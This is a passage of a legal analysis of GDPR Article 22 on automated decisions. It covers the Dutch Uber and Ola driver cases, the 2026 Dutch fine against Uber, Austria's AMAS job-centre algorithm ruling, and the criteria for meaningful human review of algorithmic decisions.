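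The appeal court had to decide only whether Article 22(1) covered the deactivations of drivers 1, 2 and 4, because the drivers had asked for information, not a declaration that the automated decisions were unlawful. According to Hiessl, the court did not discuss the exceptions for contract, law and consent in Article 22(2), because the right to information exists whether or not the automated decision is lawful. BDK Advokati's statement that Uber infringed Article 22 by deactivating these drivers therefore needs qualification. The appeal judgment gave the drivers a right to an explanation, whereas the default judgment of February 2021 had ordered Uber to restore accounts.

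### Matching, pay and scores

In the two data access cases the dispute was mostly about whether the effect was significant. Software produced the matches, prices and scores, and the companies could not point to anything like the Kraków team. The two courts disagreed about nearly every system:

| System | What it does | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's batched matching | Pairs drivers with passengers | No significant effect | Covered by Article 22 |
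| Uber's upfront pricing | Sets the price of a ride and thereby the driver's pay | No significant effect | Covered by Article 22 |
| Ola's ride allocation | Offers rides to drivers | No significant effect | Covered by Article 22 |
| Ola's earnings profile | Determines bonuses | No significant effect | Covered by Article 22 |
| Ola's fraud probability score | Labels drivers who seem likely to commit fraud | No significant effect | Covered by Article 22 |
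| Ola's penalties and deductions | Takes money from a driver for a ride the system considers invalid | Covered by Article 22 | Covered by Article 22 |
| Ola's Guardian | Alerts staff to irregularities that may indicate a safety problem | Not covered | Not covered |

The District Court had looked for effects comparable to the examples in recital 71, such as the refusal of an online loan, and for the lasting impact or exclusion that the Working Party's guidelines describe. It held that the Uber drivers had not adequately explained why matching affected them so seriously. Ola's systems had some influence on drivers' behaviour, but the court did not consider that enough. It did consider the effect of Ola's deductions serious enough, because they interfered with drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola.

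The Court of Appeal used the same guidelines and reached nearly the opposite result. It asked whether a system determined if a person could make a living as a platform driver. The claimants included drivers who had been suspended or no longer received any rides. The judges described Uber's pricing as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" that determine a driver's income, and they assessed the pricing system "taken as a whole" rather than the price of a single ride. Hiessl reports that the court also considered a temporary block on suspicion of fraud significant, which the District Court had denied.

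This is close to Mike's argument that small automated steps can fall under Article 22 together. One badly paid ride hardly changes a driver's situation, but the same software sets the pay for every ride the driver makes. But Article 22(1) refers to "a decision", and if a court may add up a year's worth of routine calculations, it is hard to say which of a platform's systems remain outside the article. Hiessl suspects that such practical worries explain the District Court's high threshold. A human can't review each match between a driver and a passenger, and a ban on automated matching would hardly help the drivers. The Court of Appeal avoided the problem because it only had to decide what the companies must explain.

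Ola's fraud probability score had a less visible effect than a deactivation, because Ola could stop offering rides to a driver it suspected without closing the account. Hiessl writes that the court classified only this practice and Uber's deactivations as profiling. The other systems could still fall under Article 22(1), which also covers automated decisions that involve no profiling.

Both courts found that Ola's Guardian system fell outside Article 22, so Ola did not have to explain its logic. The system only notifies Ola's staff. Hiessl compares it to cases of meaningful human involvement because a person telephones to check whether something is wrong.

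The ruling on ratings was mainly about access to data. Uber had shown its drivers an average star rating and argued that passengers' privacy prevented it from giving more. Both courts disagreed, and Uber and Ola had to hand over the full wording of passengers' ratings without revealing which passenger or ride each rating belonged to. Ekker also counts driver ratings among the automated decisions that the Court of Appeal recognised. Hiessl's list of those decisions doesn't include them, so the claim that ratings fall under Article 22 has weaker support than the findings on matching and pay.

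### What the companies had to explain

For each system covered by Article 22, the companies had to tell the drivers which factors the software took into account and how much weight each had "on an aggregate level". A list of every factor in a score was not enough, because drivers could not tell from it which ones were decisive. The information had to let drivers understand the reasons for a decision and judge whether to challenge it. The companies did not have to disclose technical details of the algorithm.

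For Ola's bonuses, this would mean telling drivers which aspects of their work count and which matter most. Ola would not have to publish its code or exact formula. In 2021, the District Court had already ordered something similar for the deductions, when it told Ola to communicate the main assessment criteria and their role. Gellert and colleagues believe this was the first time a European court had required a company to explain a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

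Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, sees the 2023 judgments as a partial victory for people who want explanations. He welcomes what the court required of an explanation, but criticises its view of when one is due. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) covers only decisions that meet all the conditions of Article 22(1). It turned to the English and French texts of the GDPR because the Dutch text, read literally, could also include partly automated decisions. Metikoš argues that the English and French texts can also be read broadly, since the words "at least in those cases" may refer to automated decision-making in general. He prefers the approach of the Austrian supervisory authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully automated.

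Under the court's narrow reading, if the Kraków team's review had been meaningful, Uber would not have owed any of the four drivers an explanation of the software, however much it had influenced the result. Hiessl points out that this reading also means a company that thinks its own human review is adequate need not mention the algorithm, so the people affected may never find out that there is something to contest.

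### The security and trade-secret defences

Uber and Ola argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help dishonest drivers get around fraud detection. They relied on Article 15(4), under which the right to a copy of one's data may not harm the rights of others. The District Court had thought this could justify withholding details of an algorithm. The Court of Appeal held that Article 15(4) limits only the right to a copy, not the separate right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h).

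The companies could still rely on Article 23, which allows national law to restrict GDPR rights where this is necessary and proportionate to protect certain interests, including the rights of others. Dutch law contains such a restriction. But the court found a complete refusal neither necessary nor proportionate. Under Recital 63, trade secrets should not lead a controller to refuse all information, and the companies could protect theirs by giving a partial explanation. The CJEU set its own rule on trade secrets in such disputes only in 2025.

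The court took the argument about fraud seriously. Platforms need effective fraud controls to meet the conditions of their licences, for instance in London, and a driver who knows exactly how a control works may learn to avoid it. Companies may therefore leave out some detail, but they must still disclose the main factors and their weight, which is the minimum the court had set. This creates a practical problem when a rule consists of one ratio and one threshold, because telling a driver the factor reveals everything except the threshold. The judge in the penalty case of October 2023 had to deal with such a rule.

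Ola also argued that the requests were an abuse of data protection rights because a union and a campaigning organisation were behind them. According to Worker Info Exchange, the court rejected this argument.

### Other claims that failed

The drivers did not get all the data they wanted. The District Court had held that a company need not answer a request for everything it holds unless the person specifies which information they mean. It relied on recital 63, which lets a controller with large amounts of data ask for such a specification. The Court of Appeal considered this a misreading, because neither Uber nor Ola had asked the drivers to be more specific. It still ruled against the drivers on this point because they had sued without first telling the companies that the answer was incomplete and giving them a chance to correct this.

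How specific a request must be therefore remained undecided. Hiessl thinks this matters because workers may not know what data a platform holds, particularly if it never properly told them. The Italian supervisory authority found that the delivery company Glovo had wrongly told its riders that it did not take automated decisions.

In the Uber data access case, the drivers also asked how the company's fraud detection worked. Hiessl writes that they got no explanation because the system had not affected them and they could only refer to what had happened to colleagues. But WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, states that Uber had accused the six drivers of fraud and deactivated them. If Hiessl is right, drivers must wait until the software harms them before asking how it works. German and Austrian courts later took a similar approach to credit scores.

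### The penalties of October 2023

Uber had one to two months to comply with the appeal judgments. It did not rule out appealing to the Dutch Supreme Court, but an appeal would not have suspended its duty to comply. The drivers from the deactivation case were not satisfied with what they received and went back to the District Court.

On 5 October 2023 Judge Dudok van Heel found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent them more information about the human review that followed the software's signal, but nothing meaningful about the signal itself. The judge also rejected Uber's renewed argument that the deactivations had not been automated, because the Court of Appeal had already decided the point.

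By then Uber owed €584,000 for 146 days at €4,000 a day, and the sum was still growing at that rate. Uber asked the court to cap the penalties, but the judge refused because high and unlimited payments could give the company enough incentive to comply. She added that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model. Uber owed the money to the drivers, not the state, so some newspapers were wrong to call it a fine.

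A third driver, whom the software had flagged for cancellation fees, lost. According to TechCrunch's report, *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), Uber had told him that the automated rule looked at the number of cancelled rides for which he had received a fee, the number of rides he had performed, and the ratio between the two in a given period. The judge considered this explanation clear and, for the time being, sufficient.

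The driver wanted to know the ratio at which Uber starts to suspect fraud. Uber objected that disclosing it would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below that ratio, and the judge agreed. This is sensible for preventing fraud, but it limits what the driver can argue. He can check whether Uber counted his cancellations correctly and explain why passengers cancelled, but he can't show that his ratio was normal or that Uber had set the threshold too low.

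Uber responded that the court had confirmed that human teams carried out the review. Nobody had seriously disputed that people in Kraków opened the files, but the Court of Appeal had found that Uber's evidence did not show that their review was meaningful. The District Court could not reopen that question when it enforced the judgment.

### What came after, and how far the rulings reach

The Dutch contact point for the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies handles complaints but can't impose penalties. According to the OECD, its May 2025 final statement found that Uber's practices for deactivating drivers did not meet the guidelines' requirements on transparency, non-discrimination and effective complaint procedures. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports that the Dutch supervisory authority fined Uber in 2026 over automated suspensions and deactivations.

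In a collective action, the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International is now asking the Amsterdam court to decide what the Court of Appeal left open in 2023. It argues in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim, that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides in breach of the prohibition in Article 22, and that no exception applies. It is suing on behalf of everyone who has driven for Uber since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. It wants Uber to stop these practices, destroy the data it used for them and compensate the drivers.

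The foundation had the economic consultancy Oxera estimate the damage using data from access requests. Oxera calculated that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch dataset earned less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British dataset, the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337. These figures are preliminary and were commissioned by one party, and they also imply that about half of the Dutch drivers did not lose income. Still, drivers can use the right of access to collect evidence for a claim under Article 22 itself, a use that the 2023 judgments only hinted at.

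Courts elsewhere are not bound by the Amsterdam findings and may find them hard to repeat. The judges assessed how Uber had handled a few deactivations between 2018 and 2020, so a company with better records, or Uber with a different procedure, could get a different result. Hiessl also warns that the drivers' success depended on how Dutch law distributes the burden of proof. The GDPR may not require other countries to distribute it the same way. Where a court expects drivers to prove that nobody really reviewed their files, they could lose this argument on the same facts, as they did in March 2021.

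The Court of Appeal also ruled eight months before the CJEU decided SCHUFA, so it could cite only the Advocate General's opinion in that case. A driver suing today could argue that ERAF's signal is itself the decision if the risk team draws strongly on it. However, SCHUFA did not settle whether that reasoning applies within a single company. If the driver won that argument, the quality of the human review would still matter, but as evidence of how heavily the team relied on the signal.

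## What did the 2026 fine against Uber decide, and what is under appeal?

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch supervisory authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that software had blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human involvement, and that Uber had not properly informed drivers about this. The AP confirmed the fine on 21 August, after Reuters had seen the decision (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has appealed.

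As of August, neither the AP nor Uber had published the full decision, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The public therefore knew it mainly from short official announcements and press reports, which give the AP's conclusions but very little of its evidence or legal reasoning.

### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The case began in France in 2020, when the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) complained to the CNIL, the French supervisory authority, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. That number comes from *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's supervisory authorities work together. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped the French drivers seek data about the algorithmic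 decisions that affected their work.

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), LDH's complaint, which it expanded in 2021, covered the information Uber gave drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. The CNIL could not decide the case itself because, under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. For Uber, that is the AP. The CNIL helped with the checks and the analysis of the evidence, and later examined the AP's draft decision. According to PPC Land (2026), the AP aligned the final decision with other European supervisors, so the reading of Article 22 behind the fine is not only a Dutch one.

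The AP has now fined Uber three times on the basis of this complaint:

- €10 million on 11 December 2023, for failing to inform drivers.
- €290 million on 22 July 2024, for transferring drivers' data outside the EU.
- €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026, for the automated deactivations and the poor information about them.

An unrelated fine of €600,000 dates from 2018, before LDH complained. The Article 22 part of the complaint took six years to decide, longer than OQ's complaint about SCHUFA took to reach the CJEU's ruling.

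### Which deactivations did the AP object to?

Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved on the road and how customers rated them. It automatically deactivated accounts for low ratings or suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. "There was no human assessment here", the AP wrote in a statement quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026).

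The CNIL's account separates deactivations for suspected fraud from those for low ratings. Uber's answer also differs from one kind to the next:

| Deactivation | What the AP found | What Uber replied |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | Software decided alone | These suspensions were usually brief |
| Permanent, for fraud | Not among the published findings | A human always reviewed the case |
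| Temporary, for low ratings | Software decided alone | No separate reply reported |
| Permanent, for persistently low ratings | Software sometimes decided alone | Uber never automated permanent deactivation |

The AP's finding on fraud, in the second row, concerns temporary blocks, whereas the 2023 appeal in the Amsterdam litigation was about permanent deactivations for alleged fraud. Even if the Kraków team carefully examined every file before making a block permanent, that would not answer the AP's objection if the software had already blocked the driver before the team looked at the case.

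The AP also found a breach of Article 13, because Uber had not told drivers enough about automated decision-making. The published summaries do not specify what was missing. The privacy notice from the Amsterdam case did mention automated deactivation, but a notice that discloses automated decisions can still breach Article 13 if it does not explain the logic and the likely consequences.

### No review, or too little?

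The CNIL writes that the deactivations were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide a harder question, whether the review Uber described was more than symbolic. If nobody looked at a file, there is no review to assess, so the employees' qualifications and authority don't matter.

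This makes the fine less useful as a precedent than its size suggests. On the published findings, the AP only had to decide whether there was any human judgment, so a company whose employees spend thirty seconds on each file can't learn from the fine whether that is enough. Paganini nevertheless sees the fine as part of a long disagreement about how much human judgment is needed when an algorithm's decisions affect a person's income.

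The AP's finding that no human was involved is simple, and if it is correct, the decisions were plainly solely automated. But on appeal it is easier to disprove than a finding that human review was inadequate. If Uber can produce records of employees who examined low-rated drivers before removing them, the AP would have to argue that the employees' work in those cases was not meaningful.

Missing records, which counted against Uber in 2023, may also count against it less this time, because an authority that imposes a penalty normally has to prove the violation. But the GDPR requires a controller to be able to show that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, so Uber cannot safely rely on having kept no records.

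### What Uber disputes

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. In a written statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It added that its safeguards include human reviews and a chance for drivers to appeal its decisions.

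The AP agrees that the violations have stopped. That may affect the severity of the penalty, but it does not make the earlier deactivations lawful. It is less clear whether the safeguards Uber describes existed between 2018 and 2022, since the company mostly describes them in the present tense. The appeal court will have to establish whether they did.

The main factual dispute is about permanent deactivation for low ratings. The AP says that software sometimes removed these drivers permanently, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated such decisions. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which, read literally, would concede that it once did. But those words are the journalist's paraphrase, and the flat denial to Reuters, reported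 by Sterling, is a better guide to what Uber will argue. Uber's internal records should settle the point by showing whether an employee opened the file before the account closed.

Uber also says that drivers could dispute a suspension. Even if this was true throughout the period, it would not help Uber under Article 22(1), because a chance to complain afterwards is not prior human review. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, made the same distinction in a statement quoted by PPC Land: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

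A procedure for complaints would matter more if Uber could rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). It might argue, for example, that it had to block suspected fraudsters at once to perform its contracts with drivers. Uber would then have to offer safeguards, including the right to human intervention. The AP found a violation of the prohibition, so it evidently did not accept that an exception applied, but it is unclear from the announcements whether Uber invoked one.

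### Does a short suspension affect a driver significantly?

Uber's point that fraud suspensions were usually brief raises the legal question of whether they had the significant effect that Article 22(1) requires. A driver blocked for an hour on a quiet morning loses very little, but a driver blocked for two weeks may be unable to pay the rent.

The AP looked at what happens during the block, when drivers lost their income through Uber "from one moment to the next", in Verdier's words. The CNIL also stresses that a blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, unlike the District Court before it, also considered a temporary block significant. Its judgment supports the AP, but it came from a civil court in a dispute about access to information, and a court reviewing the fine may reach its own conclusion. That court could also ask the CJEU for a preliminary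 ruling, since the CJEU has not yet said how long someone must be kept from working before the effect is significant.

Uber's argument that suspensions were "usually brief" has a weakness even if the court sympathises with it, because it implies that some were longer. Article 22 applies to each decision, so the AP could keep part of its finding by showing that software alone had imposed the longer suspensions. The argument also doesn't help Uber with drivers it removed permanently, whose loss of income is hard to describe as minor, so Uber needs to win on the facts for those removals.

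A ruling that short suspensions fall outside Article 22 could also weaken the finding on information. Lawyers dispute whether the duty in Article 13(2)(f) extends beyond Article 22 decisions, so Uber could then argue that it had no duty to explain the logic behind a short suspension.

### Why the fine is so large

The GDPR caps fines for violating Article 22 or Article 13 at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, or €20 million if that is higher. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. The fine was about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that the Irish authority imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring European Facebook users' data to the United States.

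The cap is based on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, although the violations took place in Europe and ended in 2022, because the GDPR's wording ties it to the company's current size and not to what it earned from the violation. The cap limits the fine but doesn't explain why the AP chose 1.85% rather than, say, 0.5%.

Uber's main argument against the amount of the fine is that few drivers were affected. It says 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Article 83(2) of the GDPR lists the number of people affected among the factors for setting a fine, along with the gravity and duration of the violation and the damage people suffered.

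The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected, so outsiders cannot judge whether Uber is right that the fine is disproportionate. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, but this is misleading because the 126 covers only one year of the period and excludes drivers whom software suspended for suspected fraud. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 126 accounts software closed without human involvement, which is the point in dispute. The number of complainants, 171, cannot be used instead because their complaint also concerned information and data transfers.

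The published summary also does not divide the €824,990,000 fine between the automated decisions and the poor information, as PPC Land points out. If a court upholds only some of the findings, it will have to work out how much of the fine they account for.

### The state of the appeal

On 8 October 2026 the EDPB reported that Uber had appealed and that no court had made a final decision. The Next Web writes that Dutch appeals of this kind go first to the courts, not back to the regulator. As of August, the AP had not set a payment deadline for Uber.

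The appeal may take years. Uber is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024, which came out of the same complaint. In other cases, a Luxembourg court sent a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon back to the regulator, and a Rome court annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or were still being challenged. That percentage can't be used to estimate Uber's chances, because it counts pending challenges together with successful ones.

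Drivers may seek compensation before the appeal is decided. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.io, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action on their behalf. The fine goes to the state, so drivers who lost income while blocked get nothing from it.

### Recruitment comes next

The next coordinated enforcement action by European supervisory authorities under Article 22 will cover automated decision-making in recruitment, including decisions driven by AI. For each such action, the EDPB picks one topic, which national authorities examine in parallel. It chose the topic of this action, its sixth, on 10 November 2026, according to CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*, and announced it the next day.

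The action will focus on tools that screen candidates automatically. Authorities will look at the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Participation is voluntary, and authorities were due to sign up in the weeks after the announcement. The action will start in 2027, so it has produced no findings yet.

In Uber's case, the AP could avoid deciding whether a person's involvement was meaningful. The authorities will probably have to decide this in recruitment cases, because an employer can usually name a recruiter who made the final choice, even when nobody opened some candidates' applications.

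## What makes a human review meaningful?

Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It does not use the word "meaningful", so regulators and national courts have had to work out from "solely" how much a human must contribute. The CJEU has never listed the requirements. The most detailed criteria come from regulators' guidelines, which do not bind courts, and from a few national judgments, which courts in other countries need not follow.

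### The guidelines and their status

The Article 29 Working Party adopted its guidelines on automated decisions (WP251) in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Its successor, the EDPB, endorsed them when the GDPR began to apply. According to WP251, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks.

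The guidelines also describe a sufficient review, in a passage quoted by Zwenne (2022) in *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG*. If software produces what is in effect a recommendation about someone, and a human reviews it and takes other factors into account in the final decision, the decision is not solely automated. A court can therefore check whether the reviewer considered other factors. An employee who only confirms that the software applied its own rules has arguably considered none.

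The AP published more practical guidance on 24 July 2025, after a public consultation. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), gives loan applications and online job applications as examples. The guidance pays more attention than WP251 to working conditions, such as time pressure or a confusing screen, which can lead employees to follow the system even when they have the power to overrule it.

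Several organisations asked about the legal status of the Dutch data protection authority's guidance on meaningful human intervention when they responded to its consultation, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' (AP) *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Respondents also wanted clearer definitions of terms in Article 22, including "decision". The AP can't settle those definitions, because the courts have the final say on how to interpret the GDPR. It calls the guidance an aid but already cites it when supervising others, for instance in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter about the Dutch tax authority. A Dutch company that ignores the guidance therefore takes a risk, even though the guidance is not law.

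Six requirements recur in these documents and in the case law, with very different legal weight:

| Requirement | Main source | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | WP251 | Not binding, though courts use it |
| Competence | WP251; Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | Guidelines and one national judgment |
| Access to all relevant data | WP251; Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | Guidelines and one national judgment |
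| Enough time | AP guidance, 2025 | Advice from one national authority |
| Real consideration of the case | The word "solely" in Article 22(1), as WP251 reads it | The text binds, but this reading of it is not binding |
| Hearing the person | Article 22(3) | Binding for later human intervention, but not for prior human review |

The GDPR does not require a reviewer to contact the affected person when the review takes place before the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the lack of contact with three Uber drivers only as evidence of a "symbolic act".

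The requirement that the reviewer have enough time has the weakest legal support, although the other requirements depend on it. Even an employee with full authority and a complete file cannot consider a case in ten seconds.

### When software only picks the cases to check

Public bodies often use software to choose whom an official should investigate. In advice of 10 October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that they may do this without a specific statute, provided that the official's assessment of the selected case amounts to meaningful human intervention. The public body must first check the selection for discrimination and deal with any risk it finds, and it must repeat the check periodically.

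This is hard to reconcile with SCHUFA if the official nearly always follows the software when it flags something as suspicious. In a March 2025 letter to the Dutch senate, the government read SCHUFA as covering cases where the outcome mainly depends on a calculated probability, even if a human takes the final decision (Eerste Kamer, 2025). In its view, the AP had applied that ruling to Dutch practice without weakening it. On this reading, software may select which tax returns an official opens, but the official must find out independently whether anything is wrong with them. The advice remained controversial, and members of parliament questioned the state secretaries Van Marum and Struycken (2025) about an article discussing it by the scholar Fatma Çapkurt.

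### The job-centre algorithm

The fullest judicial discussion of human review comes from Austria, where an algorithm assessed jobseekers but counsellors at public job centres made the final decision. The public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing the algorithm, called AMAS, in 2016. It estimated how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The facts are in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court (the "Administrative Court").

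AMAS used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health impairments, care duties, earlier career and the regional labour market, to sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS meant to give the most support to the middle group. People in the lowest group could still receive 90 to 95% of the support measures but not expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. VOL.AT writes that counsellors were to have the final say on such training too.

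The AMS told its counsellors to treat the result as a starting point. They had to discuss the jobseeker's chances in an interview and record any disagreement in the written agreement about support. AMAS did not take motivation, addiction, debts or housing into account, so a counsellor could know important things that the result did not reflect. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a set of slides on AI in public administration, describes the algorithm's intended role as a "second opinion".

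*Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?* (Allhutter and Mager, 2021) recounts that civil rights organisations protested against the plan. On 16 August 2020 the Austrian supervisory authority, the DSB, prohibited AMAS from 1 January 2021, when counsellors would have had to start using it, unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The DSB accepted that internal guidelines let counsellors make the final decision. But it considered that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that outsiders could not check compliance, so some counsellors might rely on the profile alone. It also argued that shorter consultations would lead counsellors to adopt the calculated value routinely.

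The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court, the lower court in this case, lifted the ban. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. It did not examine the argument about short consultations on its merits. In its view, whether counsellors really followed the guidelines was a separate matter from whether the processing itself was lawful.

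### Why the last word was not enough

The DSB took the case to the Administrative Court, which waited for the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling and decided two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) traces the connection between the two cases. The DSB lost on the general legal basis because the statute governing the AMS described its task and listed the permitted data clearly enough. But the court treated Article 22 as a separate question and annulled the lower court's decision.

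The court held that the calculated value is itself an automated decision if it decisively determines a jobseeker's group and so significantly affects that person (paragraph 79). This was true even though counsellors made the final decision, because the lender in SCHUFA had also made the final decision (paragraph 80). Otherwise, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by formally separating the calculation from the decision it shapes.

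The lower court had found that training and instructions would stop counsellors from adopting the result unquestioningly. The Administrative Court replied that this finding might show that counsellors did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but that it did not rule out AMAS being decisive. This makes the controller's task considerably harder, because a counsellor can hold a real conversation, think about the case and still give the score so much weight that it counts as the decision.

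The ruling also goes further than SCHUFA in one respect, because the AMS both calculated the value and employed the people who used it. The Administrative Court quoted the CJEU's words about a "third party" and then applied the test to the AMS's own counsellors. In Austria, at least, a score produced in-house can therefore be a decision. The judges did not explain why the test also applies within a single organisation, although the CJEU had been worried about a gap in protection between separate ones, so courts in other countries could disagree. The Administrative Court restated the test in June 2026, in a case about a credit score.

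The Administrative Court sent the case back to the lower court and required an oral hearing, without ruling that AMAS was unlawful. It could not tell whether the score was decisive, because the lower court had not established which other factors counsellors considered, how much weight those factors had, or exactly how counsellors were supposed to use the result. If AMAS fell under Article 22(1), the AMS would need a law authorising it. The judges saw no suitable provision in the employment service statute, but left open whether a legal basis existed below the level of a statute.

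### What the lower court found the second time

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time on the basis of detailed findings. PPC Land reports the following safeguards:

- Counsellors always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing his or her chances.
- They could correct the calculated value, and the software could not overwrite the correction.
- They received an explanation of each classification and could ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check whether it was plausible.
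- Their training covered what AMAS missed. For education, for instance, the model distinguished only three levels.
- The AMS tracked corrections so that it could intervene if a counsellor routinely accepted the result.
- Jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman.

The court concluded that counsellors were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the value in each individual case. The obligation is more important than the authorisation, because an employee who is only allowed to deviate can always take the easier course and accept the value.

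The DSB had relied on expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court answered that the AMS had taken sufficient precautions and that nothing indicated counsellors would treat AMAS as decisive despite them. It thus gave the AMS the benefit of the doubt, which Uber did not get in Amsterdam even though it also had internal protocols. According to the 2021 judgment that Zwenne quotes, those protocols provided for a third employee to be brought in if the first two disagreed.

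The difference arose because the drivers complained about decisions Uber had already taken, while the DSB stopped AMAS before its nationwide introduction, when there was little to assess besides the design. A pilot had started at the end of 2018, but the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, so the court had little chance to count how often counsellors had departed from the score. Its ruling is useful to an organisation designing a system, but gives weaker support to one that has used a system for years and has no figures on corrections.

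The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the DSB could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Despite the AMS's victory, its head, Johannes Kopf, said in a statement quoted by VOL.AT that the ban had wiped out almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million and that the AMS would not revive AMAS.

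### Two rules from outside Article 22

EU law on airline passengers contains a more demanding rule. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which checks it against police databases and risk criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review every match individually "by non-automated means" before passing it on. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case brought by a Belgian human rights organisation, the CJEU explained in June 2022 what this review requires.

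Member states must give the reviewers clear and precise rules. The unit must set objective criteria so that its staff can check whether a match points to a suspect and whether the software's results are discriminatory. It must also keep records so that others can check whether the processing was lawful. If the human result differs from the automated one, the authorities must prefer the human result where appropriate. The CJEU had good reason to be strict, since at least five out of six people the systems flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

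The ruling interprets the passenger data directive in the light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, not Article 22 of the GDPR, so a rejected borrower cannot demand that a bank follow it. But it comes from the same court and, unlike WP251, gives criteria for the reviewer to apply. Mike infers a similar requirement from national decisions under Article 22, which suggests that the CJEU might find the comparison useful if a national court asked it what a reviewer must do.

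The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not specify what authority, knowledge or time the human needs, but it allows the government to set out by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

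The Act does not interpret Article 22 either, since EU law on this point no longer applies in the UK. Its reference to profiling is close to the question in SCHUFA and the job-centre case, because it concerns the software's influence as well as the human's conduct. A British court can weigh the two together, whereas the Austrian judges first asked whether the score was decisive and gave no independent weight to the counsellors' power to make the final decision.

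### Why agreement rates prove little

A company accused of rubber-stamping may be tempted to show how often its staff disagree with the software. The following invented example shows why that figure is a poor guide. Suppose that software decides in 1,000 cases whether to block an account, and that it is right in 970 of them and wrong in 30. Three employees each review all 1,000 cases:

| Reviewer | Results changed | Agreement with the software | Wrong results at the end |
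|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and corrects every error | 30 | 97% | 0 |
| Confirms everything unread | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| Changes 30 results at random | 30 | 97% | About 58 |

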